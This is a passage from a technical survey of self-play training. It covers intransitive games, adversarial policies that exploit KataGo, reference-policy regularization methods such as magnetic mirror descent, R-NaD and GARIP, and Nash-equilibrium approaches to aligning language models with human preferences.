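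These ratings depend on who is in the group. With ten copies of rock, one paper and one scissors, paper's average is 0.75 and scissors' is −0.75, so paper looks like the strongest player and scissors like the weakest, although the rules haven't changed.

Balduzzi and colleagues' remedy builds on policy-space response oracles, a 2017 method that keeps a population of networks, finds the equilibrium mixture among them, and trains a new network to beat that mixture. In their variant, each network in the mixture trains against the members it already beats or ties, so that it develops its own strengths and the population stays diverse. The variant outperformed self-play in two games about dividing resources among battlefields.

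### The spinning-top picture

AlphaZero succeeded without a population, which suggests that the cyclic part matters less in some games than in others, or less at some levels of skill. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki et al., 2020) pictures a game's strategies as an upright spinning top. Height represents transitive strength, and width represents how many strategies at that height beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the upper end, where the best players are, wide in the middle and narrow again at the bottom.

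The wide middle exists because players in a long game can use their early moves to signal which strategy they are following, then play the rest of the game so that a particular side wins. Any table of wins and losses can therefore describe some set of strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains cycles of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. But these strategies sometimes lose on purpose, so they cannot be among the best. Strategies close to perfect play can rarely lose this way, which limits the cycles they can form.

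"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" measured the shape of real games with a procedure called Nash clustering. The procedure finds the equilibrium mixture over a sample of strategies, puts the strategies in that mixture into the first layer, removes them, and repeats with the rest. In rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move that loses to the other three, the first layer has three strategies and the second has one. The paper applied Nash clustering to nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on tiny boards. The samples came mostly from standard search algorithms at different settings, while the StarCraft II sample used agents from AlphaStar's league. The layers were wide in the middle and narrow at the upper end, as expected.

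In this picture, a strategy that beats every member of a full layer must belong to a higher one, so training against a population large enough to cover a layer forces progress. Self-play uses a population of one, which can stay in a wide layer indefinitely. In simulations, larger populations kept improving in games where small ones got stuck. Starting from human games, as AlphaStar did, may help by placing the first networks above the widest layers.

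The measurements don't show that self-play is safe once a program is strong enough. They cover only samples of strategies, and a sample made from ordinary search programs is unlikely to contain a strategy that is good only for beating one particular champion.

### Adversaries that beat superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, searched for such strategies against KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download. KataGo learns by self-play, as AlphaZero does. Its latest network had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days to train on V100s, graphics processors common at the time.

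"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" trained an adversary to beat a frozen KataGo, using only the adversary's own moves as training data. The adversary's tree search queried KataGo's network to predict its replies, but the attackers could not inspect the network's weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved. Because this training searches for a best response to KataGo, the adversary's results give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability.

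Training the first adversary took 20 processor-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It did so by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under computer Go rules. After Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a rule against early passing, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

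A second adversary exploits a more serious weakness. It lets KataGo build a large group of stones that closes into a ring, then surrounds and captures the group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate drops only when it is too late, often one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The next table gives its win rates against the undefended KataGo, where a visit is one step of the tree search.

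| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, and at 10 million visits it can take more than an hour per move. If the payoff is the probability of winning minus one half, KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 0.473 out of a possible 0.5.

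Both adversaries lose to human amateurs. A Go expert on the research team learned the ring attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other Go programs share the weakness. The same adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without any training against them, and humans have used the attack on several other programs. Separately, Finbarr Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary against a copy of AlphaZero that won 90% of games without search and 65% at 800 visits.

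Self-play probably missed the attack because both copies share the same mistake. If the network rates a ring of stones as safe, the opposing copy does not attack it, so the ring survives and the result confirms the estimate. More search helps only if it reaches the capture, and the network's estimates direct the search toward other moves.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with a ring attack in progress. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network using 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 processor-days, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits.

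Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs more thoroughly. They attacked later KataGo networks that had trained on many more of these special positions. They also ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat the adversary. Finally, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods step by step, which could have explained why it misjudged large rings.

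New adversaries beat all three:

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Special positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Special positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
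| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. Training that adversary took 6% of the compute used to train the defender.

The repairs made attacks harder. The separate adversary in the fifth row used less than 5% of the defender's compute, but its win rate fell to 4% when the defender had 4,096 visits. The ring attack on the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to stop them. But each defence worked mainly against the rings that KataGo had already encountered, even though the new ones look much the same to a human and are no harder for a human to stop.

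Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report better results for a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from the original attack, this design cut the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. However, the networks had learned from human games, and the test used a fixed set of old attacks, which KataGo's first repair had also handled well.

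### Strong play and high exploitability

KataGo, its adversary and an amateur form a cycle like rock, paper and scissors. If KataGo always beats the amateur, the amateur always beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo 97.3% of the time, then the equilibrium mixture uses KataGo and the adversary 34% of the time each and the amateur 32%. Nash clustering would put all three in the same layer. Adding 97 more amateurs, all equally good, raises KataGo's rating (its average payoff over the group) to 0.485, close to the maximum, and lowers the adversary's to −0.485, even though the adversary still wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo.

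Self-play raised KataGo's rating far above any human's without bringing its exploitability close to zero. This is possible because a rating averages results against the available opponents, while exploitability depends only on the opponent that does best against KataGo, which may be terrible against everyone else.

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one after receiving a two-stone handicap, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). By contrast, Wang's co-author had used the ring attack to beat an earlier KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

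Changing the network's architecture did not remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. They argue that a network whose only opponent shares its habits has little reason to explore. They don't rule out a more general problem with deep learning. They suggest alternatives such as populations of policies, as in policy-space response oracles, and the approach of DeepNash, a Stratego program that regularizes self-play towards a reference policy.

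## 2020 to 2026: regularizing towards a reference policy

DeepNash uses ordinary self-play with an added penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The penalty provides damping that ordinary self-play lacks near a mixed equilibrium, so the latest policy can converge. But it also changes the game, so training ends at a slightly different equilibrium unless the reference moves or the penalty shrinks. Developers use similar penalties when they train language models on human preferences.

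### Why the penalty makes play converge

Let r be the reference and α the strength of the pull towards it. Each player pays a penalty for its own distance from r and receives the opponent's penalty:

F(x,y) = f(x,y) − ½α‖x − r‖² + ½α‖y − r‖²

Swapping the players still flips the sign, so the new game is also symmetric and zero-sum. Its self-play gradient is

w(θ) = v(θ) − α(θ − r)

In a matrix game v(x) = Ax. Take any two strategies p and q, and let d = p − q. Then

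(w(p) − w(q))·d = dᵀAd − α‖d‖² = −α‖d‖²

The term dᵀAd is zero because A is skew-symmetric. Two learners that start at p and q and both follow w therefore approach each other, whatever the payoffs are. Mathematically, the operator −w is strongly monotone. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* proves this for a broad class of penalties and uses it to show that the penalized game has exactly one equilibrium.

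To prove uniqueness, suppose p and q are both equilibria of the penalized game, and let d = p − q. At p, a move towards q cannot help, so w(p)·(q − p) ≤ 0. Similarly, w(q)·(p − q) ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives (w(p) − w(q))·d ≥ 0. But this quantity equals −α‖d‖², so d must be zero, and p and q are the same strategy.

Convergence follows from the same identity. Let x̂ be the equilibrium of the penalized game. In continuous time, half the squared distance from x to x̂ changes at a rate of at most

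w(x)·(x − x̂) ≤ (w(x) − w(x̂))·(x − x̂) = −α‖x − x̂‖²

The distance therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt). With steps of size η, each step multiplies the squared distance by at most (1 − ηα)² + η²L², where L is the largest factor by which A stretches a vector. This is the same factor as for an eigenvalue −a + ib with a = α and b = L, so the last iterate converges whenever η < 2α/(α² + L²).

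The penalty also makes the equilibrium less sensitive to errors in the payoffs. If a game has two actions and the first beats the second by a tiny amount ε, the only equilibrium is to always play the first. If the sign of ε changes, the only equilibrium is to always play the second. With a penalty, the equilibrium moves by at most the change in payoffs divided by α, which helps when a developer estimates payoffs from noisy games.

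For a neural network, a penalty on the weights replaces the curvature S with S − αI. This adds damping in every direction, including those where a mixed equilibrium leaves S at zero. But the global proof fails because a network's payoff may curve upwards by more than α. Even if training converges, the network may still be exploitable. In the game f(x,y) = sin(x − y) with α = 0.2, the network stops 5 radians ahead of its reference, where an opponent a quarter turn further ahead beats it by 1. If the developer moves the reference to that point, the network moves another 5 radians.

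### A pull of 0.2 in the quarter-turn game

Take the quarter-turn game with steps of 0.1, where plain self-play spirals outwards, and add a pull of strength 0.2 towards a reference at r = (1, 0), which is at distance 1 from the equilibrium:

θ ← θ + 0.1[Aθ − 0.2(θ − r)]

Each step now multiplies the distance to the new rest point by √(0.98² + 0.1²) = 0.985, so the distance halves about every 46 steps. The rest point is where the rotation and the pull cancel, at θ = (0.038, 0.192). Its distance from the true equilibrium is

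0.2/√(1 + 0.2²) = 0.196

If opponents must stay within distance 1 of the origin, this is also the exploitability of the trained network.

A weaker pull reduces this bias but slows training. With α = 0.02 the bias is 0.02, but training with a step size of 0.1 no longer converges. Even at the best step size, the distance to the rest point halves every 3,466 steps, compared with every 35 for α = 0.2. Reducing the bias to a tenth therefore takes about a hundred times as many steps.

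Moving the reference avoids this trade-off. If the developer places the reference at the rest point and trains again with the same pull, the new rest point is 0.196 times as far from equilibrium as the old one. Repeating this reduces the distance from 1 to 0.196, then to 0.038, 0.0075 and 0.0015.

The procedure works in every matrix game. Let x* be a Nash equilibrium of the original game. At x̂ a move towards x* cannot help in the penalized game, so

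Ax̂·(x* − x̂) ≤ α(x̂ − r)·(x* − x̂)

The left side equals x*ᵀAx̂, which is never negative because x* loses to nobody. The right side is therefore not negative either, which means that the lines from x̂ to r and from x̂ to x* meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖x̂ − x*‖² ≤ ‖r − x*‖² − ‖x̂ − r‖²

Each new reference is therefore closer to equilibrium than the last. If x̂ equals the reference r, the pull towards r is zero and r is already a Nash equilibrium.

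This argument assumes that training reaches x̂ before the reference moves. Real training stops after a set number of steps, and the timing matters, as the quarter-turn game shows with α = 0.2 and steps of 0.1:

| Reference | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|
| None | Grows by 0.5% per step |
| Fixed at distance 1 | Settles at 0.196 |
| Reset to the current weights every 10 steps | Grows by 1.6% per reset |
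| Reset to the current weights every 300 steps | Shrinks by 81% per reset |
| Running average that moves 1% of the way to the current weights per step | Shrinks by 1% per step |

With a reset every 10 steps, the network is never far from its reference, so the pull is too weak to stop the rotation.

### A fixed reference: magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, studied a version of this method for probabilities. They named it magnetic mirror descent and called the reference policy ρ the magnet. The new policy maximizes its expected payoff minus two penalties: α times its KL divergence from the magnet, and 1/η times its KL divergence from the current policy. In a symmetric matrix game the update is

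x_i′ = [x_i · ρ_i^(αη) · exp(η(Ax)_i)]^(1/(1+αη))/Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With α = 0 this is multiplicative weights.

In rock-paper-scissors, starting from (½, ¼, ¼), a multiplicative-weights step with η = 1 raises the divergence from equilibrium from 0.057 to 0.072. With a uniform magnet and α = 0.2, the same step moves the policy to (0.466, 0.322, 0.212) and lowers the divergence to 0.050. Near equilibrium, each step multiplies the distance by about 0.96, compared with 1.15 without the magnet.

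Sokota and colleagues proved that in matrix games the divergence from the penalized equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηα per step if η is at most α/L², where L is the largest payoff. This condition would limit η to 0.2 in the example, so it is sufficient but not necessary.

With a uniform magnet, the method converges to a quantal response equilibrium, where a player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp((Ax)_i/α). Actions that earn slightly less than the best one still get some probability. At this equilibrium x̂, no strategy z does better than x̂ after penalties, so

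zᵀAx̂ ≤ α·KL(z‖ρ) ≤ α ln n

when the magnet is uniform over n actions. The exploitability is therefore at most α ln n, or 0.46 for ten actions and α = 0.2. In rock-paper-scissors there is no bias at all, because the uniform magnet happens to be the equilibrium, so tests on such games can make a fixed reference look better than it is.

For games with several moves, the proof needs a special representation of whole-game strategies. A reinforcement-learning developer would instead apply the update separately at each decision. That version converged in Sokota and colleagues' experiments, but they had no proof that it would. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves that with a policy-gradient method, the best policy visited during training approaches the regularized equilibrium. This guarantee is weaker,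 because a developer would still have to work out which policy was the best.

Sokota and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by shrinking α over time or by letting the magnet trail behind the current policy. On small poker and dice games, both variants matched or beat counterfactual regret minimization, a standard solver for games with hidden information. That solver's guarantee covers only its average play. CFR+, an improved version of it, performed best overall. *NashDreamer* (2026) mentions no known convergence proof for magnetic mirror descent with either a switched magnet or a shrinking pull.

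### Periodic snapshots: R-NaD and DeepNash

In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020), Julien Perolat and colleagues had already used a penalty to stop cycling. They extended the recurrence theorem for follow-the-regularized-leader methods to games with hidden information and several moves. They then showed that certain changes to the reward make play converge to a slightly modified equilibrium. They also showed how to recover the original equilibrium if it uses every action.

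Their later algorithm, Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), repeats three steps. It changes the reward to penalize departures from a reference policy, trains until play settles near the equilibrium of the changed game, and makes the resulting policy the new reference. *NashDreamer* contrasts this with magnetic mirror descent, which puts the penalty in the policy update instead of the reward.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, which used R-NaD to learn Stratego from scratch. Stratego players choose where to place their pieces at the start and hide the pieces' identities from each other, so bluffing matters and a predictable player is easy to exploit. DeepNash learned both placement and play without tree search or a model of its opponent. It played against eight Stratego programs and against expert players on the Gravon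 website, and it reached the level of human experts.

DeepNash is the clearest evidence that a moving reference policy works at large scale in a game that requires mixed strategies. Its developers reported that it converged to an approximate Nash equilibrium, but matches against programs and people give only a lower bound on exploitability. KataGo had also beaten strong programs and people before researchers trained an adversary that could beat it.

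### A running average: GARIP

A snapshot is out of date for most of the time it is in use. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) replaced it with a running average of the network's own past policies, which changes a little at every update. For deep networks, it averaged the weights, moving the average a fraction ρ of the way to the current weights at each update. A network with averaged weights may not play like an average of the policies, but the reference only has to be close to recent play.

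Savcı compared references by their lag, the average age of the policies they contain. If a developer resets a snapshot every K updates, its lag climbs from 0 to K − 1 and then drops back to 0, so its peak is twice its mean. A running average has a constant lag of about 1/ρ, so its peak equals its mean. Since a peak cannot be lower than the mean, the running average has the lowest possible peak for a given mean lag, at least among weighted averages of past policies.

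The peak matters because a stale reference pulls the network back towards policies it has already improved on. Savcı tested this in the Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a grid. A shared network learned by playing both sides. Savcı then froze it, trained a new attacker against it, and counted the run as collapsed if the attacker earned a positive return. Each percentage below comes from 40 runs, with ten random seeds at each of four penalty strengths.

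| Peak lag in updates | Runs collapsed with a running average | Runs collapsed with a snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 25% | 25% |
| 400 | 50% | 47% |
| 800 | 75% | 55% |

Savcı's main comparison is between a running average with ρ = 0.01 and a snapshot with K = 200, which both have a mean lag of about 100. Training collapsed in 0 of 40 runs with the running average and 10 of 40 with the snapshot. But no runs collapsed with a snapshot of K = 100 either, so the running average's advantage disappears once the peak lags match. Over all the settings tested, the collapse rates of 25% for the running average and 32% for the snapshot were not significantly different statistically. At a moderate penalty strength of 0.5, no runs in the main comparison collapsed with either reference, and the final results were almost equal. The evidence therefore supports choosing a reference that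 is not too old more than it supports choosing either type.

The running average can also fail when the pull is too strong. In matrix games, Savcı takes an optimistic multiplicative-weights step to a point x⁺ and then mixes in the average x̄ of all past strategies:

x′ = (1 − β)x⁺ + βx̄

At a Nash equilibrium the policy equals its average, so the pull towards the average is zero and causes no bias. Savcı proved that training converges from starting points near an equilibrium and conjectured that it converges from any starting point when β is small. With a large β, however, the policy and its average can become nearly equal before they reach an equilibrium, and then they hardly move while exploitability stays near 0.1. The largest safe β is smaller in larger games, and the default of 0.02 was safe up to about ten actions. On the same games, the optimistic step without any reference reached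 an exploitability of about 10⁻⁷, so adding the reference made a working method worse.

Results from four board games show where a reference policy helps. Savcı again trained a new attacker against each frozen network, and the table gives the attacker's win rate. All the networks played without tree search.

| Game | Running average | Snapshot | Fixed reference | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
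| Connect Four | 43% | 44% | 76% | 79% |
| Othello | 55% | 67% | 92% | 94% |
| Animal Shogi | 43% | 52% | 87% | 25% |
| Hex (11 × 11) | 92% | 89% | 96% | 93% |

In Animal Shogi, a small relative of Japanese chess, plain self-play did not cycle. The attacker's win rate against it fell steadily during training, from 52% to 28% in one diagnostic run. The resulting network also beat the one with a running average in 59% of their games. On the large Hex board, no method learned to play robustly.

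These win rates understate exploitability. Unless many games are drawn, an attacker that wins only 43% or 25% of the time is not a best response, because a copy of the frozen network would win as often as it lost. The ranking may still be right, but a longer search could find attacks on the networks that look safe here.

### Ordinary policy gradients with a stronger entropy bonus

Most reinforcement-learning software already penalizes a policy for moving away from a fixed reference, through an entropy bonus that rewards randomness. With n actions, a policy's entropy equals ln n minus its KL divergence from the uniform policy. An entropy bonus with coefficient α is therefore equivalent to a KL penalty with coefficient α that uses the uniform policy as the magnet. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular policy-gradient method, adds such a bonus and also limits the size of each update,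 so it closely resembles magnetic mirror descent.

Yet PPO had a poor reputation in games with hidden information. In Sokota and colleagues' tests, it did not reliably become less exploitable with more training. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues suspected that researchers had used the wrong settings. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), they compared three generic policy-gradient methods (PPO, its variant PPG, and magnetic mirror descent) with four specialized ones: neural fictitious self-play, policy-space response oracles, R-NaD, and ESCHER, a neural form of counterfactual regret minimization.

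The five test games were Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and 3 × 3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each has 6 million to 27 million information states (situations that a player can tell apart). Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability in these games in under two minutes, so their main comparison did not depend on trained attackers.

They gave every method the same tuning budget. For each game, they tried 50 random settings with three seeds each, then reran the best five with ten new seeds so that the result would not depend on a lucky seed. This took 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each.

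None of the four specialized methods beat the generic ones. R-NaD and neural fictitious self-play came close in some games, but ESCHER was not competitive in any. For policy-space response oracles, the median setting had an exploitability between 0.99 and 1 in each of the four board games. An exploitability of 1 means a best response always wins. Even the setting at the tenth percentile had an exploitability between 0.72 and 0.80.

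The generic methods did not reach equilibrium either. In a separate check with trained attackers, magnetic mirror descent had an exploitability of about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex after 10 million steps. In a game without draws, 0.20 means the attacker wins 60% of the time. Discounted counterfactual regret minimization, which stores a separate strategy for every information state instead of using a neural network, reached about 0.001 or less in both games. Preliminary experiments suggested all the neural methods would keep improving with more training.

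Results depended heavily on the strength of the entropy bonus. Values between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results, but the defaults in seven popular libraries lie between 0 and 0.01. Training with these defaults is therefore close to unregularized self-play, which probably explains much of PPO's poor reputation.

Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of their games are similar and that they tested only one representative of each specialized family. The three generic methods, as well as R-NaD and ESCHER, each trained one network for both players, while the other two methods used separate networks. The comparison shows that low exploitability does not require separate networks, but it does not isolate the effect of sharing weights.

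These results seem to conflict with the Coin Game experiment, where a fixed reference did worse than no reference. The attacker earned an average return of 7.8 against the network trained with a fixed reference and −1.7 against the one trained by plain self-play. One possible reason is that Savcı's penalty was too strong. Its standard value of 0.5 is well above the best range in the other study, although different reward scales make the two numbers hard to compare.

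### Last-iterate guarantees in theory

Theorists have studied the same bias. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews what regularization can guarantee in matrix games. If a developer sets the number of steps T in advance and chooses α to suit it, exploitability after the final step is proportional to (ln T)/T. This guarantee covers only the final step, and Cai and colleagues point out that running any low-regret method and switching to its average at the end gives the same kind of result. Shrinking α gradually gives a guarantee at every step, but at a slower rate of about T^(−1/4).

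*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) proves a similar rate in a harder setting, where games move between states and players see only the states, their own actions and their own payoffs. The algorithm shrinks its penalty more slowly while its estimates of future payoffs are still inaccurate. Its error falls roughly as t^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as much play, compared with more than 500 times under the previous guarantee. The proof assumes that play reaches every state regularly whatever the players do, and the algorithm stores a separate policy for each state.

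Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, do without a reference altogether. They object that its strength and update schedule need careful tuning, especially if the payoffs change during training. Their alternative is the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, a classical model from evolutionary game theory. Let p_i be the payoff of action i against the current strategy if it is positive, and zero otherwise, and let s be the sum of all the p_i. In symmetric self-play, where the average payoff is zero, the rule is

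dx_i/dt = p_i − s·x_i

Every profitable action gains probability in proportion to its profit, even if the player has never used it, and all actions lose probability in proportion to their current share. In rock-paper-scissors at (½, ¼, ¼), only paper is profitable, with profit p = ¼. The probabilities change in the direction (−⅛, 3/16, −1/16), which moves the policy closer to the equilibrium, whereas the plain gradient (0, ¼, −¼) is perpendicular to the direction of the equilibrium.

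A measure of remaining profit, Γ = ½Σp_i², shows that this always works. Its rate of change is

dΓ/dt = pᵀA(p − s·x) = −s·pᵀAx = −2sΓ

The term pᵀAp is zero because A is skew-symmetric, and pᵀAx equals Σp_i² because p_i is zero whenever action i has a negative payoff. So Γ falls until no action is profitable, which is the definition of equilibrium. Since s² ≥ 2Γ, exploitability falls at least as fast as 1/t in continuous time.

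With discrete steps and exact payoffs, Zhang and Stella prove that Γ falls as t^(−2/3), which bounds exploitability by a multiple of t^(−1/3). With noisy payoffs, they guarantee convergence only down to a level that depends on the noise. The rule counts positive errors and ignores negative ones, so an action that earns nothing looks profitable on average. Using more games per estimate reduces this bias, but taking smaller steps does not remove it. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with drifting payoffs, the method stayed closer to equilibrium than a regularized method did.

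Cai and colleagues took a different route and turned average play into current play. Each player runs an ordinary low-regret algorithm in the background, which produces strategies x₁, x₂ and so on, but actually plays their running average x̄_t. The background algorithm needs to know the payoffs against x_t, which nobody played. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, the player can recover them:

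Ax_t = t·Ax̄_t − (t − 1)·Ax̄_(t−1)

Suppose the background algorithm's first two strategies are rock and then paper. In round 2 both players play the average, half rock and half paper, against which rock, paper and scissors earn (−½, ½, 0). Doubling this and subtracting the payoffs against rock, (0, 1, −1), gives (−1, 0, 1), the payoffs against paper. The background algorithm therefore behaves exactly as if its own strategies were being played, while the players always use the average of those strategies.

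When the method runs optimistic multiplicative weights in the background, exploitability after T rounds is proportional to (ln n)/T for n actions, and this guarantee holds in every round without a penalty. If players see only the payoff of the action they chose, the rate slows to about T^(−1/5). With neural networks, the method has the same problem as every other averaging scheme, because payoffs are not linear in a network's weights.

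## 2023 to 2026: language models trained as their own opponent on human preferences

Human preferences define a symmetric game for language models. A model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a judge, either a person or another model, picks the better one. Let A_ij be the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers answer i to answer j, minus one half. One of the two answers always wins, so A_ij = −A_ji. For a given prompt, a policy is a probability distribution x over all possible answers, and its payoff against another policy y is f(x,y) = xᵀAy. Rock-paper-scissors has the same payoff formula but far fewer actions. Both players already have the same role, so the game needs no coin toss to assign roles.

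*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed training language models towards the equilibrium of this game. An equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy.

### Preferences that run in a circle

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. It then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that people prefer answer i to answer j are r_i − r_j, so preferences cannot form a cycle.

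A group can have cyclic preferences even if each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of people rank three answers 1 > 2 > 3, another third rank them 2 > 3 > 1, and the rest rank them 3 > 1 > 2. Then two thirds prefer 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1.

*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) uses an uneven cycle of preferences as a test case. Answer 2 beats answer 1 in 90% of comparisons, 3 beats 2 in 90%, and 1 beats 3 in 80%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds around the cycle must sum to zero, but here they sum to ln 9 + ln 9 + ln 4, or about 5.8. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison scores answer 3 highest, because it wins the most comparisons overall (55%). A language model that maximizes this reward always gives answer 3, so it loses 80% of the time to an opponent that always gives answer 1.

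No single answer can be the equilibrium, because another answer beats it. The equilibrium mixes the three answers with probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. Against this mixture, answer 1 loses an average of 0.4 × 3/11 to answer 2 and gains an average of 0.3 × 4/11 from answer 3, so its average payoff is zero. The other two answers also average zero.

Munos and colleagues argue that the mixture also represents a divided population better. In their example, each of three groups strongly prefers one answer to another and is otherwise indifferent, and these preferences form a cycle. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the equilibrium gives the three answers 35%, 35% and 30% of the time. A model that maximizes a fitted reward always gives the same answer, and switches completely to another if the first group grows slightly larger than the others.

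Many prompts may have no such cycle. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* points out that if a majority prefers one answer to every alternative, the equilibrium always gives that answer, however narrow the majority. Plain self-play can converge on these prompts, so cycling is mainly a risk where no answer beats all the others.

### Nash-MD and self-play preference optimization

Munos and colleagues add a penalty of strength α for moving away from a reference policy ρ, which is usually the model before preference training. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, first mixes the current policy with the reference:

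m_i ∝ x_i^(1−ηα) · ρ_i^(ηα)

It then takes a multiplicative-weights step from this mixture, with the mixture as the opponent:

x_i′ ∝ m_i · exp(η(Am)_i)

Nash-MD is not quite self-play, since the model trains against a version of itself that is closer to the reference policy. Magnetic mirror descent also pulls the policy towards the reference, but its opponent is the current policy.

With suitably decreasing steps, Munos and colleagues proved that the last iterate converges to the equilibrium x̂ of the penalized game:

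KL(x̂‖x_T) ≤ 8/(α²(T+1))

For α = 0.1, the bound falls below 0.1 after about 8,000 steps. The proof assumes exact win rates and a separate adjustable probability for every answer, which a neural network does not have.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, used multiplicative weights without a fixed reference. In each round of their method, SPPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and a preference model compares them in pairs. If w is an answer's average win rate, training fits

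ln(new probability/old probability) ≈ η(w − ½)

by least squares. An answer that wins more than half its comparisons becomes more likely. The exact update would also subtract a normalizing term, which Wu and colleagues replace with a constant.

They proved that the average of the policies approaches the equilibrium of the original game at a rate of 1/√T if the network can represent every ideal update. The latest policy has no such guarantee. In the three-answer game, when the policy is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the answers win 39%, 46% and 64% of their comparisons. An exact step with η = 1 moves the policy to (0.178, 0.478, 0.343), and its KL divergence from equilibrium rises from 0.122 to 0.127. Using the average policy would require keeping every round's model, and Liu and colleagues knew of nobody who had done this with language models.

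Direct Nash Optimization, another method from 2024, has the same gap. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* that the method's theory covers a uniform mixture of all rounds, but the practical version selects a single checkpoint and trains on filtered pairs of answers.

### Guarantees for the latest policy

Later methods apply the remedies from the theory of small games. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO, 2024) keeps the fixed reference but uses the current policy as the opponent. Liu and colleagues prove that exact updates of this kind shrink the divergence from the penalized equilibrium by a constant factor per step if η ≤ α/(α² + ½). Their method, COMAL, replaces the reference with the latest policy each time INPO converges, as R-NaD does. The divergence from an equilibrium of the original game then never rises, and the last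 iterate converges to an equilibrium.

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) adapts magnetic mirror descent to language models, and *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) does the same with the extragradient step. Both aim at last-iterate convergence. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and Du (2025) showed that optimistic multiplicative weights, after an initial phase, converges at an exponential rate to the equilibrium of the original game without any regularization penalty.

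COMAL's proof assumes an equilibrium that gives some probability to every answer the initial model can produce. Chen and colleagues' result for optimistic multiplicative weights assumes the same for every possible answer. A language model gives almost any string of words some probability, so the equilibrium would have to include nonsense. Both assumptions also fail whenever a majority prefers one answer to all others. For COMAL, the assumption may be needed only for the proof, because the version of the moving-reference method that uses squared distances works in every matrix game.

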